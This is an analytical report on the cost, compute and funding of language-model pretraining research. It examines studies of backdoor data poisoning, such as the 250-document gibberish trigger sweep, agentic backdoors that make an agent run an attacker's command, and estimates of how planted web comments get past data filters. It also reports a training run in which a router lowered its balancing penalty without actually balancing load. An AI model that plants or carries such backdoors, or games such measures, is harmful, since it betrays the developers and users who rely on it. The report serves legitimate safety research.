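Souly and colleagues don't disclose the processor type, GPU-hours or cost of the sweep in their paper or its appendices. These details are also missing from Anthropic's post, the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, and the short notice by Xander Davies and Yarin Gal on the website of Gal's group at Oxford. In their acknowledgements, the researchers name two British public clusters, Baskerville, for the Pythia experiments, and Isambard-AI, which they don't link to any particular experiment.

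Anthropic's own researcher ran the models, so Anthropic most likely supplied the machines for the sweep. This is an inference, and the general thanks to Isambard-AI suggest another possible source. Nobody outside the partnership can say how large Anthropic's contribution was, and a group planning a similar study has only the FLOP rule to go by. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, published the type and number of their processors, the speed they reached and the value of the contract.

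### What 250 documents did

The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts of text to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is, on average, as unpredictable as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores higher than fluent text. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they found the text noticeably worse.

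The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 planted documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 on average by the end of training. It failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest models and about 0.007 per cent for the 600-million-parameter models trained on the least text. The outcome was much the same even though the share varied more than fortyfold.

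The timing of the backdoor is better evidence than the final scores that the number of planted documents matters. A model with 500 planted documents has trained on about 125 of them after a quarter of its training, while a model with 250 reaches that number halfway through. If the number matters, the backdoor should appear about twice as late in the second model, and Anthropic's charts show roughly that. With 500 documents, perplexity starts to climb after 20 to 25 per cent of training at all four model sizes. With 250, it starts to climb between 45 and 60 per cent at the three larger sizes.

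The runs with half and double the usual text rule out the explanation that larger models learn faster by just enough to offset the dilution. In the 600-million-parameter models, the climb comes after about 150 to 250 planted documents whether the model trains on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, so the clean text quadruples while model size stays constant. The sweep didn't vary the amount of text for the two larger sizes, so for them the claim depends on the pattern across sizes.

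The number of poisoned documents needed was near-constant, but results still differed somewhat between model sizes. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last, after about three quarters of its training. Its perplexity increase ended at around 240, while the larger models ended between 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the gap closed. The smallest model seems to need more examples, which fits the earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer.

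The well-known figure of 250 is also imprecise. Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of planted documents, so the minimum could lie anywhere above 100 and up to 250. In the runs with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the attack's effect began to climb after the models had trained on about 100 to 125 planted documents, so 100 may have been only slightly too few for them.

The minimum probably also depends on how the developer trains the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth. The amount of clean data made much less difference. Success passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

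Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these fine-tuning results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2 ÷ *n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Solving the formula for an 80 per cent success rate gives about 32 examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 37 when *n* is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the experiments required, so the formula is useful only for the trend, and the researchers warn that many other functions would fit. The trend is very flat, with a hundredfold increase in clean data adding about five examples.

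A count that is stable across dataset sizes can therefore still change with the learning rate. Souly and colleagues do not report the learning rates or batch sizes (the amount of text a model reads between updates to its weights) they used in the sweep, so another group that repeated the sweep with different settings and got a different minimum would have trouble working out why.

### From gibberish to a working attack

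A backdoor that makes a model insert flaws into code or drop its safeguards is more serious than one that makes it produce gibberish when it sees a strange phrase. Anthropic points out that earlier studies found these more serious behaviours harder to plant. The sweep can't show whether they would take 250 documents or 25,000, or whether the number would stay constant as models grow.

Commercial models also go through much more training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, so they do not demonstrate a complete attack. Their small tests suggest that many backdoors would not survive. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in a Pythia model. These tests favoured the defender, because the corrective examples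 targeted exactly the behaviour the attack had planted, which a real developer would not know. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had found that a gibberish backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, though with far more planted text.

The partners assess the practical danger differently. The Independent quotes Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, both of the Alan Turing Institute, as saying that it would be "relatively easy" for an attacker to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Anthropic argues that attackers could already produce enough documents, and that their main difficulty is getting them into a particular training set. It also argues that the new result helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger to its own products, but its point about access is sound. The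 250 articles are easy to write, but they also have to stay online until a crawler arrives and then pass the developer's filters.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to get poisoned documents into training data. They simulated an attacker who posts text in the public comments of ordinary web pages, using stored copies of the pages to avoid affecting real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages, text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that the Allen Institute for AI uses for its own training data. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13 per cent chance of success, and an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation,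 but it takes much more work than one might expect for 250 documents, and website or crawler operators are more likely to notice it.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the kind of planted gibberish used in the sweep, but about two thirds of planted claims about the world survived. The attack that Souly and colleagues had enough compute to test 72 times is therefore one of the easier ones to filter out, and a less conspicuous attack might get through.

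### Tests in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It came mainly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Carlini and Rando were among the co-authors. It took up the two questions the sweep had left open, which were whether poisoning could produce a harmful behaviour and whether that behaviour would survive later training. The models were meant to become agents that carry out computer tasks by issuing commands, and the backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

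Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, then put them through three stages of clean training. The backdoor survived these stages when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent ran the backdoor command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was something a user's request might naturally contain, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string that the attacker had to supply.

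That result is worrying, but 0.1 per cent of this corpus is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with the rare trigger and the largest model. The backdoor then appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for a model with the same trigger and the full amount of planted text. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of the 2025 sweep. That much text reliably produced gibberish in a raw model, but it had almost no effect when the behaviour was more complex and the model went through further training. This was a single run, and its design doesn't separate the effect of the harder behaviour from that of the later training.

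In their review of earlier work, Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues as showing that planted behaviours survive later training. Souly and colleagues don't claim this, and their appendix suggests the opposite. Hu and colleagues' new result is better evidence on this question than the 2025 study.

Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same corpus, so they could not test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. Their design did isolate the effect of model size, and the attack became stronger in larger models: with the more natural trigger, success rose from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40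 per cent of the effect, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. The studies differ in the planted behaviour, the later training and the range of model sizes, and either pattern could fail to hold in models a hundred times larger.

Graf and colleagues' results before instruction tuning also fit poorly with a simple rule that the effect depends on the count of planted documents. They kept the planted share fixed and increased the training text with model size, so the largest model trained on about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. The effect stayed roughly the same. The older view, that the effect depends on the share, would predict this, although the effect may already have reached its ceiling in the smaller models.

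*Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, directly challenges the 2025 result. Its poisoned examples lead a model to bring up a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The researchers concluded that the percentage of poisoned examples matters, in contrast to the 2025 finding. However, at such high counts, the effect of extra poisoned examples might have levelled off anyway.

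The trigger may explain much of this disagreement. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. But the web is full of ordinary sentences about aircraft makers and religions, and training on them counteracts a planted preference. If so, a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, while a general bias depends on their share of the training data. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

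It also fits work on a broader kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality, without any backdoor. They pretrained small models and compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean versions on clean text. With *ε* for the share of corrupted data, the relative increase in perplexity followed:

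Δ(*ε*) ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and the exponent *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues prove that under smooth, well-behaved conditions *a* should equal 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Their models gave exponents that were not whole numbers, and most of the paper is a theory of why. For this kind of harm the share is the natural measure, and the shares they used were larger than those in studies of backdoors.

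*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the account based on triggers. In this fine-tuning study, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to answer a particular user in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. The minimum appeared to shift with the batch size, so this sharp threshold may not be evidence for a fixed number. The amount of clean data also mattered. A model trained on poisoned examples alone hardly showed the effect, and adding some clean data strengthened it, but too much weakened it again once the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example.

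In the 2025 sweep, 250 poisoned documents were scattered over an entire pretraining run. The attack worked even though nearly all batches must have contained none of them, so the limit in *Homeopathic Learning* can't apply to pretraining in the same form. But the limit makes the missing batch sizes a bigger problem for anyone comparing the two studies.

None of the 2026 studies repeats the sweep, although Graf and colleagues use its figure of 250 poisoned documents as the target for their simulated attacker. Even the follow-up by Hu and colleagues, which has ties to Anthropic, was smaller. By the FLOP rule, its 36 models poisoned at the main rate took about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain, less than a fifth of the sweep's total. Hu and colleagues ran the lower rates only once, citing limited compute.

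A partial replication would be much cheaper than the original. Retraining only the 54 models with 600 million or 2 billion parameters would cover every comparison that changes the amount of clean text but not the model size. This would take about 11,400 GPU-hours, or $23,000 at the assumed rental price, which a university group could pay without a corporate partner.

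## The Allen Institute for AI: a nonprofit that pretrains its own open models

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, in 2014. It had about 200 employees in March 2026, according to the local technology news site GeekWire. Ai2 keeps a pretraining team on staff and has released several generations of language models since 2024. EleutherAI and Anthropic, by contrast, each joined with partners for a single study, after which the people and machines could move to other work.

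Ai2 calls its language models OLMo, spelled Olmo since the third generation. They are fully open, meaning that Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the exact pretraining text mix, the pool of 9 trillion tokens they had selected it from, and logs of the training runs. They also released a sample of 150 billion tokens for groups with less compute.

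With all this, an outside researcher can check whether a document was in the training data, or retrain the model without it. Other groups now work this way too. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with other fully open models, including Apertus, Stanford's Marin, and LLM360's K2-V2.

### The machines behind each generation

Ai2 trained its first models on other organisations' computers. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the team used up to 256 nodes of LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, with four AMD MI250X GPUs in each node. LUMI belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, and CSC, a Finnish computing centre, hosts it. LUMI has 2,978 GPU nodes, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), so Ai2 used nearly 9 per cent of them at its peak.

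Ai2 credits a partnership with AMD and CSC for its access to LUMI. AMD probably had a commercial reason to help, since most developers trained language models on Nvidia chips and a successful model trained on AMD's would be good publicity. Ai2 also used 27 nodes of Nvidia A100s at MosaicML, which later became part of Databricks. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks MosaicML for code and advice but doesn't mention free machine time, so Ai2 may have paid for the nodes.

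Ai2 moved to large Nvidia clusters for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on two clusters called Jupiter and Augusta. Cirrascale Cloud Services operates Jupiter, which has 1,024 H100s in Austin, Texas. (It is unrelated to JUPITER, the European supercomputer in Germany.) Augusta appears to be a Google Cloud machine, but it is unclear whether Ai2 pays the full price for it.

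| Generation | Largest model | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Main machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2024) | 7 billion parameters | 2.46 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Up to 256 LUMI nodes; 27 nodes of A100s |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 32 billion | Up to 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Jupiter and Augusta |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | A cluster of 1,024 H100s |

The estimates apply the FLOP rule to the largest model of each generation. The estimated computation rose more than tenfold between the first generation and the second, then levelled off. Ai2 looked for further gains in better data and in training after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that their best 32-billion-parameter model nearly matched the performance of Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

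Ai2's language team shares at least some of these machines with other projects. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a report on models that control robots, describes Jupiter as an Ai2 cluster and reports a pretraining time of 90 hours for the robot model. Jupiter still had 1,024 H100s then. It is unclear whether Ai2 owns those processors or leases them from Cirrascale, but either way it can use a large cluster for successive projects. EleutherAI did not have that when it began its filtering study.

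### What Olmo 3 cost

Ettinger and colleagues account for the cost of Olmo 3 in days of cluster time. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 H100s dedicated to the project:

56 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 1.376 million GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

| Stage | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
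| Midtraining, two runs of 100 billion tokens | 512 for each run | 1.5 days |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | 1 day |
| Post-training | Varied | 9 days |

Post-training turns a text predictor into a usable assistant through steps such as fine-tuning on example answers and rewarding correct solutions. It took a sixth of the time because the team ran each step several times to find good settings. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they needed this trial and error because the theory for this stage is less developed. They also lost at least a day of post-training to unstable hardware or software.

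About a fifth of the GPU time in the first stage of pretraining was presumably lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems, which Ettinger and colleagues include in their timings. The 32-billion-parameter model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the first stage took about 977,000. The team had already produced two generations of models, so a group planning its first large run should allow for losses at least as big.

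The $2.75 million also excludes later training. Ai2 continued the final stage of post-training for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same rental price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 1.376 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1, which is therefore somewhat too low. The same table lists roughly 6 million GPU-hours on a newer chip for Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

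Experiments before the main run are a larger omission. Ettinger and colleagues developed their methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied them to the large one. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates, from the institute's internal research, that exploratory work accounts for 82 per cent of a training effort "in some cases". If Olmo 3 were one of those cases, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million in compute, before salaries.

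The smaller Olmo 3 model is a better comparison for safety research. It has 7 billion parameters, about as many as EleutherAI's filtered models, but was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, nearly 11 times as much text. At the measured speed of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, that takes about 214,000 GPU-hours, or $430,000 at $2 each. Training one such model would have used up most of EleutherAI's $476,000, even though $2 is much less than the hourly price EleutherAI's contract implies. Under the FLOP rule, the training took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as all 72 models in the poisoning study together.

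A developer can thus use the same compute to train either one fairly knowledgeable 7B model or a family of less knowledgeable ones. Ai2 trained a single model because people were going to use it, while Souly and colleagues needed a family of models to answer their question.

### The NSF–Nvidia award

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project led by Ai2 whose models will handle images and other data as well as text. NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. According to GeekWire, the project will last five years, so the funding averages about $30 million a year.

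NSF's share comes from a programme for research infrastructure that is too expensive for an ordinary grant but smaller than a national facility. Ai2 receives it under a cooperative agreement, a federal award that involves the agency more closely than a grant does. Some of the combined funding goes to research teams at four universities. One of them, the University of New Hampshire, receives more than $500,000, according to Potier (2025) in *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research*.

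At least part of Nvidia's share is its own products. Writing for the company in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, Wells says the support includes Nvidia software and HGX B300 systems, which are servers built around a newer GPU than the H100. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a notice on a website for researchers, describes the whole $77 million as "technology, resources, and expertise". Ai2 calls it an investment. None of them says how much is cash and how much is equipment.

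The split affects how this award compares with a research grant. Ai2 can't pay engineers with equipment, and a server costs Nvidia less to make than a customer would pay for it. If most of the $77 million is hardware at list price, Ai2 still gets full use of the machines, but it has much less freedom than it would with $152 million in cash.

Ai2 (2025) named Supermicro as the supplier of the server platforms and Cirrascale as the manager of the new hardware. The institute therefore relies on a contractor to run the cluster day to day, as it does with Jupiter, so its own staff can concentrate on training.

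The award is meant to give American scientists open models trained on scientific data and literature. NSF lists new materials, protein function and "core weaknesses in today's large language models" among the first applications. Safety research might fit under the last of these, but NSF does not mention it. The agency links the project to the White House's AI Action Plan and to American leadership in open models. Like EleutherAI, it also argues that the cost of building powerful models limits what academic researchers can study.

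In May 2026, Ai2 announced that the new cluster was running. It did not give the number of GPUs, and said it prioritized effective use and sharing of the capacity over raw scale. It credited the project with several results, including Molmo 2, a model that understands video, and Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a new architecture. Ai2 says Olmo Hybrid can match earlier models with about half as much training data in some cases. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter version whose post-training ran on 32 to 64 GPUs at a time. At least some of this work came out before the May announcement, so it probably relied on older machines.

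*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, an October 2026 technical report by Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, gives a better idea of what the new hardware can do. It describes how they rebuilt Ai2's training software for mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them, for example 4 of 128.

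The FLOP rule has to change for such a model, because only the active parameters count:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Adding experts makes the model larger without increasing this figure. But Tao and colleagues found that their early versions slowed down as they added experts, even though the useful calculation per token barely changed, because the machines still had to store, move and update all the weights. Their new software reduces this overhead. They measured its speed on models ranging from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 GPUs to 1.2 trillion on 512 B300s.

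These measurements of training speed don't show that Ai2 has finished training a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. The tests probably ran on the OMAI cluster, since both use B300s. If so, the cluster has at least 512 GPUs.

While trying to make training faster, Tao and colleagues also came across a small case of a problem safety researchers will recognise, in which a model optimises a measure at the expense of the measure's purpose. Developers add a penalty to training so that the router spreads tokens evenly among the experts. The team saw the penalty fall while the actual imbalance grew, because the router had learned to reduce the penalty without spreading the tokens evenly. They support this with a worked mathematical example and one training run.

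### Departures and a change of funder

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him for its Superintelligence team, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two senior researchers, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi co-led the OLMo project and was a principal investigator on the NSF–Nvidia award, and Krishna had led work on the Molmo models.

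Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of charitable money.

Ai2's main source of that money was changing too. Allen's company Vulcan funded the institute at first, and his estate took over later. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create, now provides most of Ai2's support. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing its general annual funding with funding for individual projects that Ai2 proposes. They expected it to favour practical applications over building open foundation models.

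A spokesperson for the foundation replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its wider strategy. That reply doesn't contradict the reported change in process, but the sources for the change were anonymous, and they were predicting what the foundation would prefer. Hilf and GeekWire's sources agree that Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes, so any cut would come later.

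Ai2 continued pretraining models. In a May 2026 interview on the institute's website, interim chief executive Peter Clark called open models "fundamental" to its work. Ai2 also announced there that it was preparing the next generation. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, returned to lead research on the models. Clark was still interim chief executive in August or later, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, a profile on a conference website. At the end of November, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small language models.

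The loss of experienced people is easier to see. The October report on training software lists eleven authors, with a note that five of them, including the software's lead developer, did the work while at Ai2. Such a note usually means that an author has since left. Besides Hajishirzi, the five include Dirk Groeneveld and Pete Walsh, who both helped develop the base models for OLMo 2 and were core contributors to Olmo 3.

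So far, this seems to have changed who does the pretraining more than whether Ai2 does it. Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro are both much smaller than the largest Olmo 3 model, which could mean that Ai2 has lowered its ambitions. The new software suggests it hasn't, since training small models doesn't require support for a trillion parameters. A large model trained mainly by the new team would be much better evidence than the small models or the software.

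### Safety work at an institute that builds models

Ai2 carried out its main training runs to make good open models, not to test hypotheses about safety. It has no version of Olmo 3 trained with biology removed from the data or with a known number of planted documents, so researchers can't compare Olmo 3 with a matched model as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs.

Even the two sizes of Olmo 3 cannot be compared cleanly. The 32-billion-parameter model had twice the peak learning rate of the smaller one and processed twice as many tokens per weight update. The team also ended its pretraining early, at 5.5 trillion tokens. These are sensible ways to get a good model out of a fixed amount of cluster time, but any of them could cause a difference between the two models. For the larger model, the team ran midtraining twice and merged the results, whereas a safety experiment might have kept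 them separate to see how much they differed.

Some of Ai2's releases do have an experimental purpose. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues took the base model and trained it by rewarding correct answers, without the usual steps in between. They removed material that overlapped with the pretraining data, so that an improvement could not come from answers the model had already seen. Other researchers had run such experiments on models whose pretraining data was secret, so they could not rule out that explanation.

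Olmicro comes closer to what safety experiments require. Its models share one architecture and training recipe, and Ai2 saved checkpoints throughout training. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which covers the two smaller sizes in the poisoning study. Ai2 presents Olmicro as a successor to EleutherAI's Pythia. But it designed Olmicro for studying how abilities develop, and researchers who want to measure the effect of adding or removing documents still have to do some training.

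Ai2's safety work mostly takes place outside its main training runs. Its researchers helped build WildGuard, a 2024 classifier that detects harmful requests and harmful answers from finished models. Clark named understanding how models behave and making them more reliable as one of the institute's priorities, which partly overlaps with safety. Graf and Hajishirzi, who both worked on Olmo 3, estimated in a 2026 study how much planted text would get through Ai2's data filters. They studied this safety question about pretraining with much smaller models built for the purpose.

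### A standing team with few funders

A permanent team can reuse earlier work that a temporary partnership has to redo. Ettinger and colleagues kept OLMo 2's method of splitting text into tokens and most of its settings, so they could concentrate on data and longer documents. They also made the reward-based stage of training four times as fast, and the next project can start from that software. Tao and colleagues describe several failed attempts to speed up training, which other teams can avoid repeating. A group formed for one paper has less reason to record such failures.

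Ai2 publishes much of this knowledge, so it survives when people leave. The judgement of someone who has seen a large run fail is harder to replace. Ai2's public code and logs make it easy for richer employers to assess its staff, and Microsoft's hiring in March shows how quickly a nonprofit can lose its senior researchers.

Dependence on a few funders also has mixed effects. The NSF–Nvidia award lasts five years, a long time in this field, and it continued through the change of leadership. EleutherAI had nothing comparable for its filtering study. But the award covers a stated purpose, and if GeekWire's sources are right, Ai2 is losing the funding that it could spend as it liked. Other donors also tend to pay for particular projects. In November 2026, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*).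 That money is for projecting climate change and won't fund language model training.

Such restrictions could make it hard for Ai2 to run safety experiments such as training a filtered version of Olmo 3 7B. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell whether filtering would still work on a model trained on ten times as much text. Ai2 has already published the unfiltered Olmo 3 7B, with its data and settings, so only the filtered version would need training. On 1,024 H100s, pretraining would take about nine days without interruptions and cost around $430,000 at the assumed rent, less than 2 per cent of the award's yearly average. But none of Ai2's large funders has named such research as a priority, so Ai2 would have to take the nine days from work that a funder has asked for, or find a new funder.

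## When an existing open checkpoint can replace a new run

A study can save more than the cost of a baseline model by starting from a checkpoint that someone else saved partway through a run, an approach researchers call continued pretraining. The earlier part of the run may have cost thousands of dollars, but the checkpoint is free to download.

A researcher can keep training a model from its weights alone, but continuing the same run also requires the optimizer's state, the order of the training data and the code. The optimizer bases each update partly on running averages of earlier updates, and without those averages the first updates can be erratic. The data order shows which documents the model has already trained on and which come next, so a researcher can replace a few and keep the rest. The code supplies the other settings, such as the batch size and learning rate schedule. With all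 four, an outsider can finish the run almost exactly as the developer did, then finish it again with one thing changed.

### Poisoning Pythia halfway through

Souly and colleagues used Pythia for the second set of experiments in their poisoning study because EleutherAI had published everything needed to resume its training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model after 71,000 of its 143,000 training batches, loaded the saved optimizer state and kept the original batch size of 1,024 sequences. They still needed outside help. The work ran on Baskerville, and the researchers thank Hailey Schoelkopf for help with the Pythia models.

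The planted text taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. To make each poisoned example, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in ordinary English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. The model therefore had to produce fluent German after the trigger, whereas the models in the 72-model sweep produced gibberish.

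A Pythia sequence is 2,048 tokens long, so each batch holds about 2.1 million tokens. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, the FLOP rule gives the following estimates:

| Stage | Batches | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's run up to the checkpoint | 71,000 | 149 billion | 4,300 |
| One resumed run with poisoned data | 300 | 0.6 billion | 18 |
| Clean training afterwards | 1,700 | 3.6 billion | 103 |

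At $2 per GPU-hour, a poisoned run costs about $36, while the training it builds on would have cost $8,600, so the researchers could try many mixtures of clean and poisoned data. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 per cent) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

As in the sweep, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Runs with less frequent poisoned batches needed more training to reach the same number, and so included more clean text, but this made little difference. The result therefore held for another family of models and another kind of backdoor.

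The model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates. The sweep could hardly have revealed this effect. If its batches were the same size as Pythia's, the largest models were trained on one of their 250 planted documents about every 500 batches, so the number of documents and the number of poisoned updates were practically the same.

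To test whether earlier training on clean text protects a model, the researchers also took checkpoints from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained them on ten fully poisoned batches. They held the learning rate constant to keep the comparison fair. All three checkpoints had learned the backdoor well after four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, learning the backdoor took a similar number of batches, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

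Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on the data mixture used to plant it. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. Souly and colleagues had only three such comparisons and drew no general rule from them.

These experiments don't show what happens to a model that is poisoned early in training. The 1,700 batches are about 2 per cent of the 72,000 that remained in the original schedule after the halfway checkpoint, so a backdoor that survives that long could still disappear before the end. The poison was also far more concentrated than an attacker could expect, with at least 100 poisoned examples in every poisoned batch. All the runs continued the same model, so they can't show whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as models grow, the question the sweep was meant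 to answer.

One of the experiments did reach the end of the training schedule. The researchers took the checkpoint at 142,000 batches, trained it on five poisoned batches, and then trained it on clean data for the remaining 995 batches. The backdoor weakened but did not disappear. A full run would have given close to the same result for an attacker whose text arrived in the last 1,000 batches.

### Which questions a late checkpoint can answer

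An experiment on training data compares two training histories. Suppose a full run has *T* batches and the histories first differ after batch *k*. Up to that point they are the same run, so a researcher with the checkpoint from batch *k* needs to train only:

2 × (*T* − *k*) batches, instead of 2 × *T*

If the developer has published the finished model, it can serve as the control, and the researcher needs only *T* − *k*. This loses no accuracy, because a new run would have passed through the same checkpoint. The approach works for questions about adding data late in training.

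If the training histories differ from the first batch, *k* is zero and the two runs share only their random starting weights. This is the case when a researcher wants to know what a model is like without any training on a subject. An ordinary checkpoint could replace the new run only if later training could erase what the model had already learned about that subject.

Two studies suggest that further training of an existing checkpoint does not fully replace a new run on filtered data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that a prompt could still bring it out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of a subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters,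 an attacker needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo document filtering as to undo the unlearning, and 13 times as many to undo a finer filter that removes individual tokens. The advantage of filtering grew with model size, but at this size it was modest for document filtering, the kind EleutherAI used.

The filtering study's own unfiltered model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives a more direct indication. According to its model card, it scored 36.1 per cent on the biology test with hidden options before annealing and 36.3 per cent after. Filtering only the annealing data would have been too late, because the model had already learned nearly everything the test could detect.

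The rule, then, is that continuation suits questions about adding data late, and questions about never having seen the data need a new run.

### New runs with OLMo's code and data

Outside safety researchers have often used OLMo without continuing its training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* used Ai2's training code and 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the original OLMo corpus, but started from random weights. The study involved 35 pretraining runs, covering five model sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, under seven poisoning settings. It tested whether four planted behaviours would survive instruction and safety training: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, obeying harmful requests and favouring one product or false fact over another. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, all of them survived except obeying harmful requests.

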